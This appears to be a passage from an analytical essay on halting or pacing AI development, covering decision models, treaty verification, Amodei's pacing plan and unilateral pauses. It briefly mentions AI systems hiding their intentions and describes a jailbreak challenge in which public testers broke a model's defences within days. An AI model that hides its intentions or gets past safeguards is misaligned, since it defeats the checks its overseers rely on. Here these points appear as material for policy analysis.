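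A halt on AI could become permanent in the same way. If developers had to prove that a new system was safe, they might never succeed, because a capable system could hide its intentions. The overhang would grow every year, so resuming would look more dangerous. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would campaign to keep the ban. Bostrom says that whoever is in charge when the halt is due to end may prefer to wait a little longer, and so may their successors. Existing treaties offer little help, since Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty.

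But AI differs from human cloning, which few companies or governments stood to profit from. A country that resumed AI development could gain great wealth and military power, so the pressure to end a halt would be much stronger. Germany gave up nuclear power, which was valuable, but other countries kept their reactors. For humanity to lose advanced AI permanently, almost every country would have to keep up the ban for generations. A ban that had lasted too long would also still be reversible, unlike extinction.

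### The power to enforce a halt

A ban that lasted for generations would need strong enforcement, which would get harder every year. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by an estimated factor of three a year, training that takes 59,000 chips today would take only one chip ten years from now. Inspectors could at first watch a limited number of large data centers, but they would later have to watch ordinary computers, and perhaps what scientists tell one another.

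Bostrom fears that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He also warns that exempting national security would move AI work into the military, where the public could see less of it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has a similar worry in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He supports preparing to slow AI down, but thinks that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power, and doubts that something like a world government would be desirable even if it made AI much safer.

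Advocates of a halt reply that AI itself could concentrate power. Scher and colleagues point to its use in mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. They accept that their treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but think the present course creates more. Reasonable people could disagree about this, because it compares two futures that nobody has seen.

The length of the halt matters more for this cost than for any other. Governments could enforce a halt of a year or two through the specific supply chain that produces the scarce chips needed for frontier training. Carlsmith cites International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as a precedent, and few people regard those as a step towards tyranny. A halt of several decades would probably need far more intrusive methods, unless governments also stopped algorithms and chips from improving.

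### Weighing delay against risk

A simple calculation shows how these costs combine with the risk. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the chance of catastrophe if there is no halt.
- *T* is the length of the halt in years.
- *k* is the rate at which alignment research reduces the chance of catastrophe during the halt.
- *d* is the cost of each year's delay, as a share of the value of a good outcome.

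After *T* years the chance of catastrophe is *p* × e^(−*kT*), where e is about 2.718. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of a good outcome, the total expected loss is:

*p* × e^(−*kT*) + *d* × *T*

The first term falls as the halt goes on, and the second rises. Another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than *d*. At the start, a year reduces the risk by about *k* × *p*, so if *kp* is no greater than *d*, the best halt is none at all. Otherwise the loss is least at:

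*T* = ln(*kp*/*d*) / *k*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% (*p* = 0.2), research reduces it by roughly a tenth each year (*k* = 0.1), and each year of delay loses 1% of a good outcome (*d* = 0.01). The best halt then lasts about seven years. It halves the chance of catastrophe to 10% but loses 7% to delay, so the total loss falls modestly, from 20% to about 17%. A halt of more than about 16 years would be worse than none.

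| Chance of catastrophe (*p*) | Rate of improvement (*k*) | Best halt if a year costs 1% (*d* = 0.01) | Best halt if a year costs 0.1% (*d* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 7 years | 30 years |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | None | 60 years |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | None | 16 years |

These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody has measured *k*, and small changes in any of the three inputs can change the result from a long halt to no halt. For instance, if research is slow, a 20% risk of catastrophe does not justify even a one-year halt at a cost of 1%.

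The other costs fit into the same calculation. If each year in the seven-year example also brought a 1% chance of the halt becoming permanent, *d* would roughly double, and it would be best not to halt at all. An overhang adds a single risk at the end instead of one each year. If the jump added more than about three percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, it would cancel the whole benefit of the seven-year halt.

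The calculation leaves out rivals who keep going and the dangers of new state powers. It assumes that research progresses steadily, although it might stall or speed up. It also fixes the length of the halt in advance, whereas people could extend or shorten a real one as they learned how the research was going.

### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom weighs the same things but measures them in years of life. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching now increases the average person's life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

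A moratorium, however, is a choice between launching now and launching later. For that choice Bostrom derives the best waiting time:

*t* = ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

In this formula *p*₀ is the initial chance of catastrophe and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ afterwards (1 in 1,400). When both death rates are small compared with *r*, the formula is almost the same as the one above, with *m*₀ in place of *d*.

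The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover many combinations. These are the waits when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year:

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life afterwards is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
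| The same, and people are averse to gambling with their lives | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Under the assumptions in the last row, a launch after an eight-year wait would still carry a risk of about 21% that everyone dies.

The short waits depend heavily on the death rate of 2.5%. Bostrom chose it to give an average of 40 more years of life, but the true rate over the next few years is much lower, because most people now alive are not close to death. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With a rate of 1%, which allows for people growing older, the formula gives a wait of almost nine years at an initial risk of 20%, instead of eight months. The risk below which it is best to launch immediately falls from about 19% to about 8%. So even for someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, the case for hurrying is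 weaker than the table suggests.

In a more elaborate version, safety research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. If that system is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to wait about nine months after it is ready before launching it. If developers could also speed up the work of building it, they would do best to launch about 1.3 years from now instead of almost six. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and it is nearly the opposite of a halt at today's level.

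This version relies on the disputed idea that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems. It also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong before launch, but the July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could do harm.

### Economic growth against extinction

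In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant chance each year of causing extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

Economists use a number, often written θ, to describe how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, so enough growth can make up for a considerable risk. If θ is 2, the first doubling adds as much as all later growth put together, so people who are already well off have little reason to risk their lives for more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) studies a risk of extinction that builds up over time and finds that society should accept very little risk if θ is above 1, however fast the economy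 grows, and much more if θ is 1 or below.

Jones also found that a society should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising incomes. Extra years of life seem to lose their value more slowly than extra income. To measure this decline, Bostrom uses a value of 0.26 for years of life, taken from research in health economics, whereas economists often assume a value between 1 and 2 for income. The argument for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends mainly on AI making people live much longer. Without that, greater wealth is a weak reason to hurry, at least for people who are already comfortable.

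### Whether future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people now alive. If future generations count too, extinction is much worse, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed. But a few years' delay does those generations almost no harm, so in the simple calculation *d* falls towards zero and the best halt gets longer. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of over 10 million years.

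Even on this view, a halt should not last forever, because other dangers continue during it. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and similar dangers had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending civilisation, and superintelligence would remove that danger, *d* would be about 0.001. The best halt in the first row of the table would then be 30 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares risks in this way and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks, which is a reason for concern if a small group makes the decision.

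In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores what people now alive want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his point is good because a model that only adds up expected years of life treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a fifth of humanity. Many people would think the 20% chance much worse, since it could leave nobody alive.

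A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that the person-affecting assumption practically determines the answer, and that people alive today do care about humanity's future. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on distant generations than on the current population, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic seems right, and someone who gives future people even modest weight should be willing to wait longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

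Häggström would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. The same requirement could apply to a long halt, because people who might otherwise have lived to benefit from AI would die during it without having agreed to wait.

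## Agreements between rivals, slower schedules, and how a halt would end

A halt has much greater drawbacks if only some developers follow it, because the others can take the lead. After the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a halt by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes this objection and tries to answer it with game theory.

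A country that stopped alone would also gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### A race between two countries

An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Two countries each choose whether to halt or to race. If both halt, each gains 6. A country that races alone gains 10, and the other loses 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gains 3 on average. If either country races, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which each loses 20, which lowers each country's expected gain by 20*p*.

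| One country | The other | What the first can expect | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Halts | 10 − 20*p* | 8 | 4 |
| Halts | Races | −4 − 20*p* | −6 | −10 |
| Races | Races | 3 − 20*p* | 1 | −3 |

At *p* = 0.1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings 8 instead of 6 if the other halts, and 1 instead of −6 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 6 if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

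At *p* = 0.3, a country whose rival halts should halt too, because halting yields 6 and racing yields 4. If the rival races, the country does better to race, because racing yields −3 and halting yields −10. Both countries therefore want a joint halt, but either will abandon it if it expects the other to cheat. The best response to a rival that has halted changes at *p* = 0.2, where racing and halting both yield 6.

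Above that point, the outcome depends on trust. A country should halt if it thinks the chance that its rival will also halt is greater than 7/(3 + 20*p*). This threshold is 78% at *p* = 0.3 and 54% at *p* = 0.5, so countries that see more danger need less trust to halt.

Inspections can raise this trust and make cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors have a chance *v* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to restart its programme. A cheat who is caught ends up in an ordinary race worth 3 instead of a solo win worth 10. At *p* = 0.1, cheating on a halt is then worth 8 − 7*v*, which is less than 6 once *v* is above about 29%. So two governments that think the risk is modest could still keep to a halt, provided inspectors would catch about one cheat in three in time.

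The example assumes that one country racing is as dangerous as two. If two rivals would cut corners to beat each other, one of them could make everyone safer by dropping out. With these numbers, though, that country would benefit from dropping out only if doing so lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 35 percentage points.

### When a halt is in a country's own interest

Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a more detailed model. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. They use four variables:

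- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leading country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) is how bad a catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely. At *C* = 2 it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how far luck, and not the size of the lead, decides who gets there first.

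A country that pauses takes no risk, while one that races moves faster but creates a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure partly on surveys of AI researchers.

Let *s* be the chance that a racing country's win is safe (0.85), and let *r* be the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A country does better to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

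*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1−*s*)/σ)] × *r* − 1

It does better to pause even though the rival races if:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [e^((1−*s*)/σ) − 1] × *r* − 1

For two evenly matched countries (*r* = 0.5), the formulas give these results:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
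| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps a share, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if *C* is below 1.6, as in the example at *p* = 0.1. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they need to trust each other, as at *p* = 0.3. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction will probably put *C* well above 1.6, so on this model the governments' main problem would be trusting each other.

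A large lead makes a joint pause harder. If the leading country has a 90% chance of winning, it will pause once *C* reaches about 1, even if its rival keeps racing. But the country behind will keep racing until *C* is about 3.7, because it has little to lose and cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

An important weakness of the model is that it assumes developers can make superintelligence safe by taking longer, which is one of the main things in dispute. A country that "pauses" in the model keeps developing AI, but more slowly and with perfect safety, and even if both countries pause, one of them eventually wins. Roussel and colleagues show that a government could rationally prefer a slow, safe route to a fast, dangerous one, but they don't show that a safe route exists.

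They also argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as very costly. Their evidence is the 2023 letter, a 2023 statement about extinction signed by the heads of leading AI companies, opinion polls, the AI safety institutes that several governments set up, and an executive order by President Biden that is no longer in force. Some of this evidence came from the Future of Life Institute itself. It shows that concern has spread, but not that any government fears a catastrophe more than losing to a rival. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that adding more countries would probably make a joint pause harder, and that politicians facing an election may not act in their country's long-term interest.

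### Checking that rivals comply

Governments can look for the thousands of expensive chips that another country would need to train a frontier model, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on this. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. The United States and China would each be free to gather their own evidence about the other.

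Inspectors would have three jobs. They would find existing chips, using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. They would track new chips as they left the factories, which is easier because so few companies can make them. They would also check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training runs. At first inspectors would need to be in the data centers, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.

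Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, above which a run requires approval, and two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴. Small hidden clusters would therefore be harmless at first, but would become more of a problem as algorithms improved.

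*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building enforcement into the chips. A chip might stop working unless its owner renewed a licence, or it might connect only to a fixed set of other chips, too few to train a frontier model. Sellers would also have to check who their customers were, as banks do, and governments would set production quotas for chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled drugs. One author belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, but the paper acknowledges that some of the mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that need new hardware.

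Checking would be weakest in these areas:

- **Chips already sold.** Owners may not declare them all. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, so it would not help that hidden chips were a shrinking share of the total.
- **Open violations.** The treaty would leave the chips in place, so a government that decided to break it could start a large training run quickly. If the signatories dismantled the chips and the factories, the same government might need a decade or more to rebuild.
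- **Research.** A new algorithm leaves no trace in a power bill. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. A single idea can also matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' normal progress at once.
- **Other ways of making AI more capable.** A limit on training does little about methods that improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan depends on large-scale training remaining essential.

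Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower the limits whenever tests show that smaller training runs are producing equally capable models. This seems workable for gradual progress, but it would give little warning of another leap like the transformer.

Nuclear inspections are the most encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered undeclared enrichment sites in Iran and found discrepancies in what North Korea had declared. North Korea then announced that it was leaving the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Its case shows that an agreement can fail even when inspectors do their job, because other governments have to be willing and able to act on the findings. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions and allow countries to go further to disrupt a forbidden project, but that threat is much less credible against China or the United States than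 against a small state.

### What would justify ending a halt

Governments would be more willing to start a halt if they knew how it could end. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that limits the computation used to train a model, and asks what conditions should be met before they raise the limit. A good condition would be accurate, meaning it would be met only if the danger had fallen. It would also be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke puts accuracy first and grades possible conditions on all four qualities.

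| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set date | Low | High | Arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |
| No serious incidents with existing AI | Medium | High | Says little about more capable AI, and opponents could stage an incident |
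| A single international AI project | Medium | High | Needs unprecedented cooperation, and could itself become very powerful |
| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" | Low | Low | Governments may dispute whether the events justify it |

Progress in safety is the condition people care about, but it is very hard to write down. One possibility is to require a capable model that nobody can trick into producing harmful material. Finke describes a company's attempt at such a test. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got past its defences on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result would have relaxed the limit because of a defence that later failed.

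Another possible requirement is that researchers can fully explain a model's outputs using concepts inside it that people understand, but nobody has a precise measure for that either. The signatories could also leave the judgement to a council of experts. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they might be more or less cautious than the council, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently.

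Finke proposes starting the halt without first settling the conditions. The signatories would set up an organisation to work them out during a five-year term. If they could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The notice period is that long because the fastest builders have needed about four months to put up a frontier data center, so the members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one.

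Such clauses have a mixed record. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and lasted until Japan gave notice that it would leave. In 2002 the United States used an extraordinary-events clause to quit a missile defence treaty with Russia. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The default outcome if the signatories cannot agree may matter more than the wording of the conditions. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposal, refuse the extension and wait for the term to run out. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until the danger has passed, so a government that wanted to prolong the halt could refuse to accept that the danger was over. Each default gives one side a reason to block agreement. Expiry is probably the better default for a short moratorium,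 since countries would be more likely to join. It would be a poor default if the hardest alignment problems took decades to solve.

Finke imagines the signatories raising the limit in steps rather than all at once. At each step, they could check whether their safety methods still worked on slightly more capable models, which a complete stop would not allow. A halt that ended this way would become a strict form of pacing.

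### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei wants to pace AI development without halting it first. In his November 2026 essay, he gives three reasons for rejecting a halt: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is a strong reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a halt that China also observes and both sides can check. The benefits of AI count against a long halt more than a short one. His belief that developers can build AI safely is the point in dispute. So his reasons do not rule out a short, verified halt by both countries, unless nobody could arrange one.

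The plan Amodei published in September had three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this cooperation could be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the idea within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*.

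The November essay turned this into a proposal for legislation. Its most specific measure is a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement. When a company trained a model much more capable than its predecessors, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve future ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait would set a minimum length for each cycle of self-improvement and give people time to study the new model.

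Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, and can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. According to Parekh, the company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, and is moving over 100 more.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied in January,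 according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors did not seem to expect the delay to do the company much harm. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. Outsiders cannot tell, although evaluators inside the company might be able to.

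Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is a slight underestimate.

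All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the two months the group expects from the proposed legal wait are far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain for alignment work. To gain that much, either the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the plan's other measures would have to supply most of the time, such as blocking models that reach a set level of capability before safety has caught up.

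Häggström makes a similar complaint with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. He considers even that generous to Anthropic. He is more troubled that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors do too. He thinks someone on course to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

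This principle is persuasive if delay is certain to help. Amodei would reply that a delay by the most careful company might hand the lead to a less careful one and make disaster more likely. Häggström's arithmetic does not account for that possibility.

Amodei believes that a careful company near the front of the field can lead its rivals to improve their safety practices, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When applicants tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he says, those companies take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is real, but he thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate", so raising other companies to them would not justify how much Anthropic's competition speeds up AI development. He also denies that good management and moderate caution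 are enough to make superintelligence safe, a claim he says Amodei asserts more than he argues for.

Amodei concedes in his essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's best point is that, if so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep part of its influence. The only evidence either of them offers on how much it would keep is Amodei's stories about recruitment.

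### Stopping alone

Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, even if nobody else paused. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, saying that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The six-week delay in November was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it.

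In June Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading companies would have to join and show credibly that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who has written about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not believe it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

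The argument over stopping alone became heated in November, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, criticising people who want companies and their employees to "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He would most like everyone, including governments, to pause together. Failing that, he would like the companies most concerned about alignment to agree on a pause among themselves, as he explains in a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. If that fails too, he wants the careful companies to stay as far ahead as they can and use their lead to make their most powerful systems safe before rivals catch up.

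Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. He thinks companies can take costly precautions only while they have a lead, so a pause by the leaders would push everyone into riskier behaviour. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.) The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that Alexander's last resort is effectively the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both, people who are sure they are the good side build the dangerous technology as fast as possible so that the bad side cannot get it first.

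A commenter on StanislavKrym's post put numbers on the case for staying in the race. Suppose a company believes there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would lower the chance to 60% if the rival continued, but it might also persuade the rival to stop. If a joint halt would raise the chance to 90%, stopping alone would be worthwhile as long as it had more than a two-in-three chance of persuading the rival.

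That is a demanding condition, and Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a kind of pause that avoids most of it. A leading company would stop its capabilities research on terms it set itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if others did not follow. Suppose a failed pause shrank the company's lead slightly and so lowered the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%. A one-in-six chance of persuading the others would then be enough to justify the pause. Irving's proposal also meets Decker's objection, because a company that can restart after a few months does not give up its lead for good.

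The company would find it difficult to decide when the pause had failed. Rivals might promise to stop soon, or slow down without stopping, and the company would fall behind while it waited to see whether they would stop. Irving admits that companies rarely act on evidence this ambiguous. A company might also end the pause too early, since its staff and investors would gain from resuming.

All these calculations depend on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals, and several companies can believe this at once. Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that it would happen even without him. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) starts from the premise that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. A company's own estimate that it is 20 percentage points safer than the others is not a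 good enough reason unless someone outside the company has checked it.

### Talks between the United States and China

No agreement between the United States and China limits how capable AI can become. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

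Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety and keep its limits on chip exports to China. The limits protect the American lead, which gives the United States something to bargain with and time to be careful. But they also make cooperation harder, because they give China a reason to suspect that a proposed halt is meant to keep it in second place. Lifland thinks the early pause he proposes would help convince China that the United States is serious.

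Scher and colleagues expect any treaty to grow in stages, beginning with openness and small measures that build confidence. A hotline fits that early stage because each government would learn something about the other's accidents, though it would not reveal whether either was secretly training a more capable model.

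## Which parts of the decision AI researchers are expert in

Both sides of the debate over a halt appeal to AI researchers. Supporters quote Hinton and Bengio. Opponents can point to the many researchers who go on making models more capable, and who presumably think it is right to do so. Sceptics have an argument for giving that approval little weight:

- (a) The decision whether to halt AI research mixes technical questions with questions about values and about alternatives outside the field.
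- (b) AI researchers are experts on only some of these questions.
- (c) People who believe in a field are more likely to join it.
- (d) Researchers gain if their field continues.
- (e) Their approval is therefore weak evidence that it should continue.

Steps (c) and (d) are claims about people and need evidence about careers and money, while steps (a) and (b) are claims about the decision. Physicists argued over similar claims in the 1960s, when governments had to choose between particle accelerators, nuclear reactors and trips to the Moon.

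### Whether scientists should judge their own field

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, expected this growth to end, forcing governments to choose between fields. His essay *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) offers two sets of criteria. Internal criteria, which only specialists can judge, concern how well scientists do the work: whether the field is ripe for progress and whether its people are competent. External criteria concern why anyone should do the work. They are technological merit (whether it serves a practical aim worth having), scientific merit (how much it helps neighbouring sciences) and social merit (what it does for human welfare).

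Weinberg thought the external criteria mattered more, and that specialists were bad at applying them. The government relied on panels of experts who shared enthusiasms and always wanted more money and more people for their field. He complained that on such a panel "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields, so that low-energy physicists would help judge high-energy physics and experts on conventional energy would help judge nuclear energy.

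Frontier AI does extremely well on the internal criteria, since its researchers are capable and its models keep improving. But this doesn't rebut the case for a halt, because the field's rapid progress is one reason people want one.

Weinberg then graded five fields himself. He gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, while admitting that he was "not unbiased". He wrote that with a tenth of the effort going into manned spaceflight, engineers could develop reactors within 10 to 15 years that would tap enough fuel for millions of years. Breeder reactors, the type he meant, still supply almost none of the world's electricity. He gave high-energy physics poor marks. Victor Weisskopf, then head of CERN, the European laboratory for that field, replied in Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964) that he accepted all three external criteria but not the way Weinberg applied them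 to high-energy physics. So two eminent physicists agreed on the test, and each used it to defend his own field. Both may have been right, but better criteria are evidently not enough if insiders apply them.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, took the opposite view in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle, which many helpers finish fastest by working in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that fits. If one person directed them all, the group would be no cleverer than that person. In his view, each scientist understands only a small part of science but can judge neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements produce a common standard from astronomy to medicine. He concludes that governments can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but will fail if they try to steer it towards the public good.

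This objection is serious against a halt that tries to stop capabilities research and spare alignment research, because governments would then be shaping the field. It is much weaker against a general halt, because Polanyi allows that people might come to abhor the progress of science and stop whole branches of it, as the Soviet Union stopped genetics for 25 years. He also leaves the work of industrial and government laboratories out of his argument, and companies build frontier models.

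One of Polanyi's examples even counts against relying on researchers. In January 1945, on a BBC radio programme, someone asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi concludes that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. But if scientists cannot foresee what their work will lead to, there is also little reason to trust their assurance that it will turn out well.

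Adams, a CERN physicist whose essay is in the same anthology, proposed a budget rule based on self-government. A government would count the active university scientists in each field of basic research and multiply by the cost of keeping one at work, about £30,000 a year in high-energy physics. If governments funded AI this way, the field's budget would grow as it attracted more people, whatever they were building. Adams did not extend the rule to applied research. He hoped that if nuclear fusion ever stopped being worthwhile, scientists would "have the courage to speak out first" rather than wait for outsiders to notice.

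### Questions of fact that science cannot settle

In *Science and Trans-Science*, Weinberg (1972) used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that sound scientific but that scientists cannot answer. One of his examples is whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit for the public at the time, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing this directly with the usual 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

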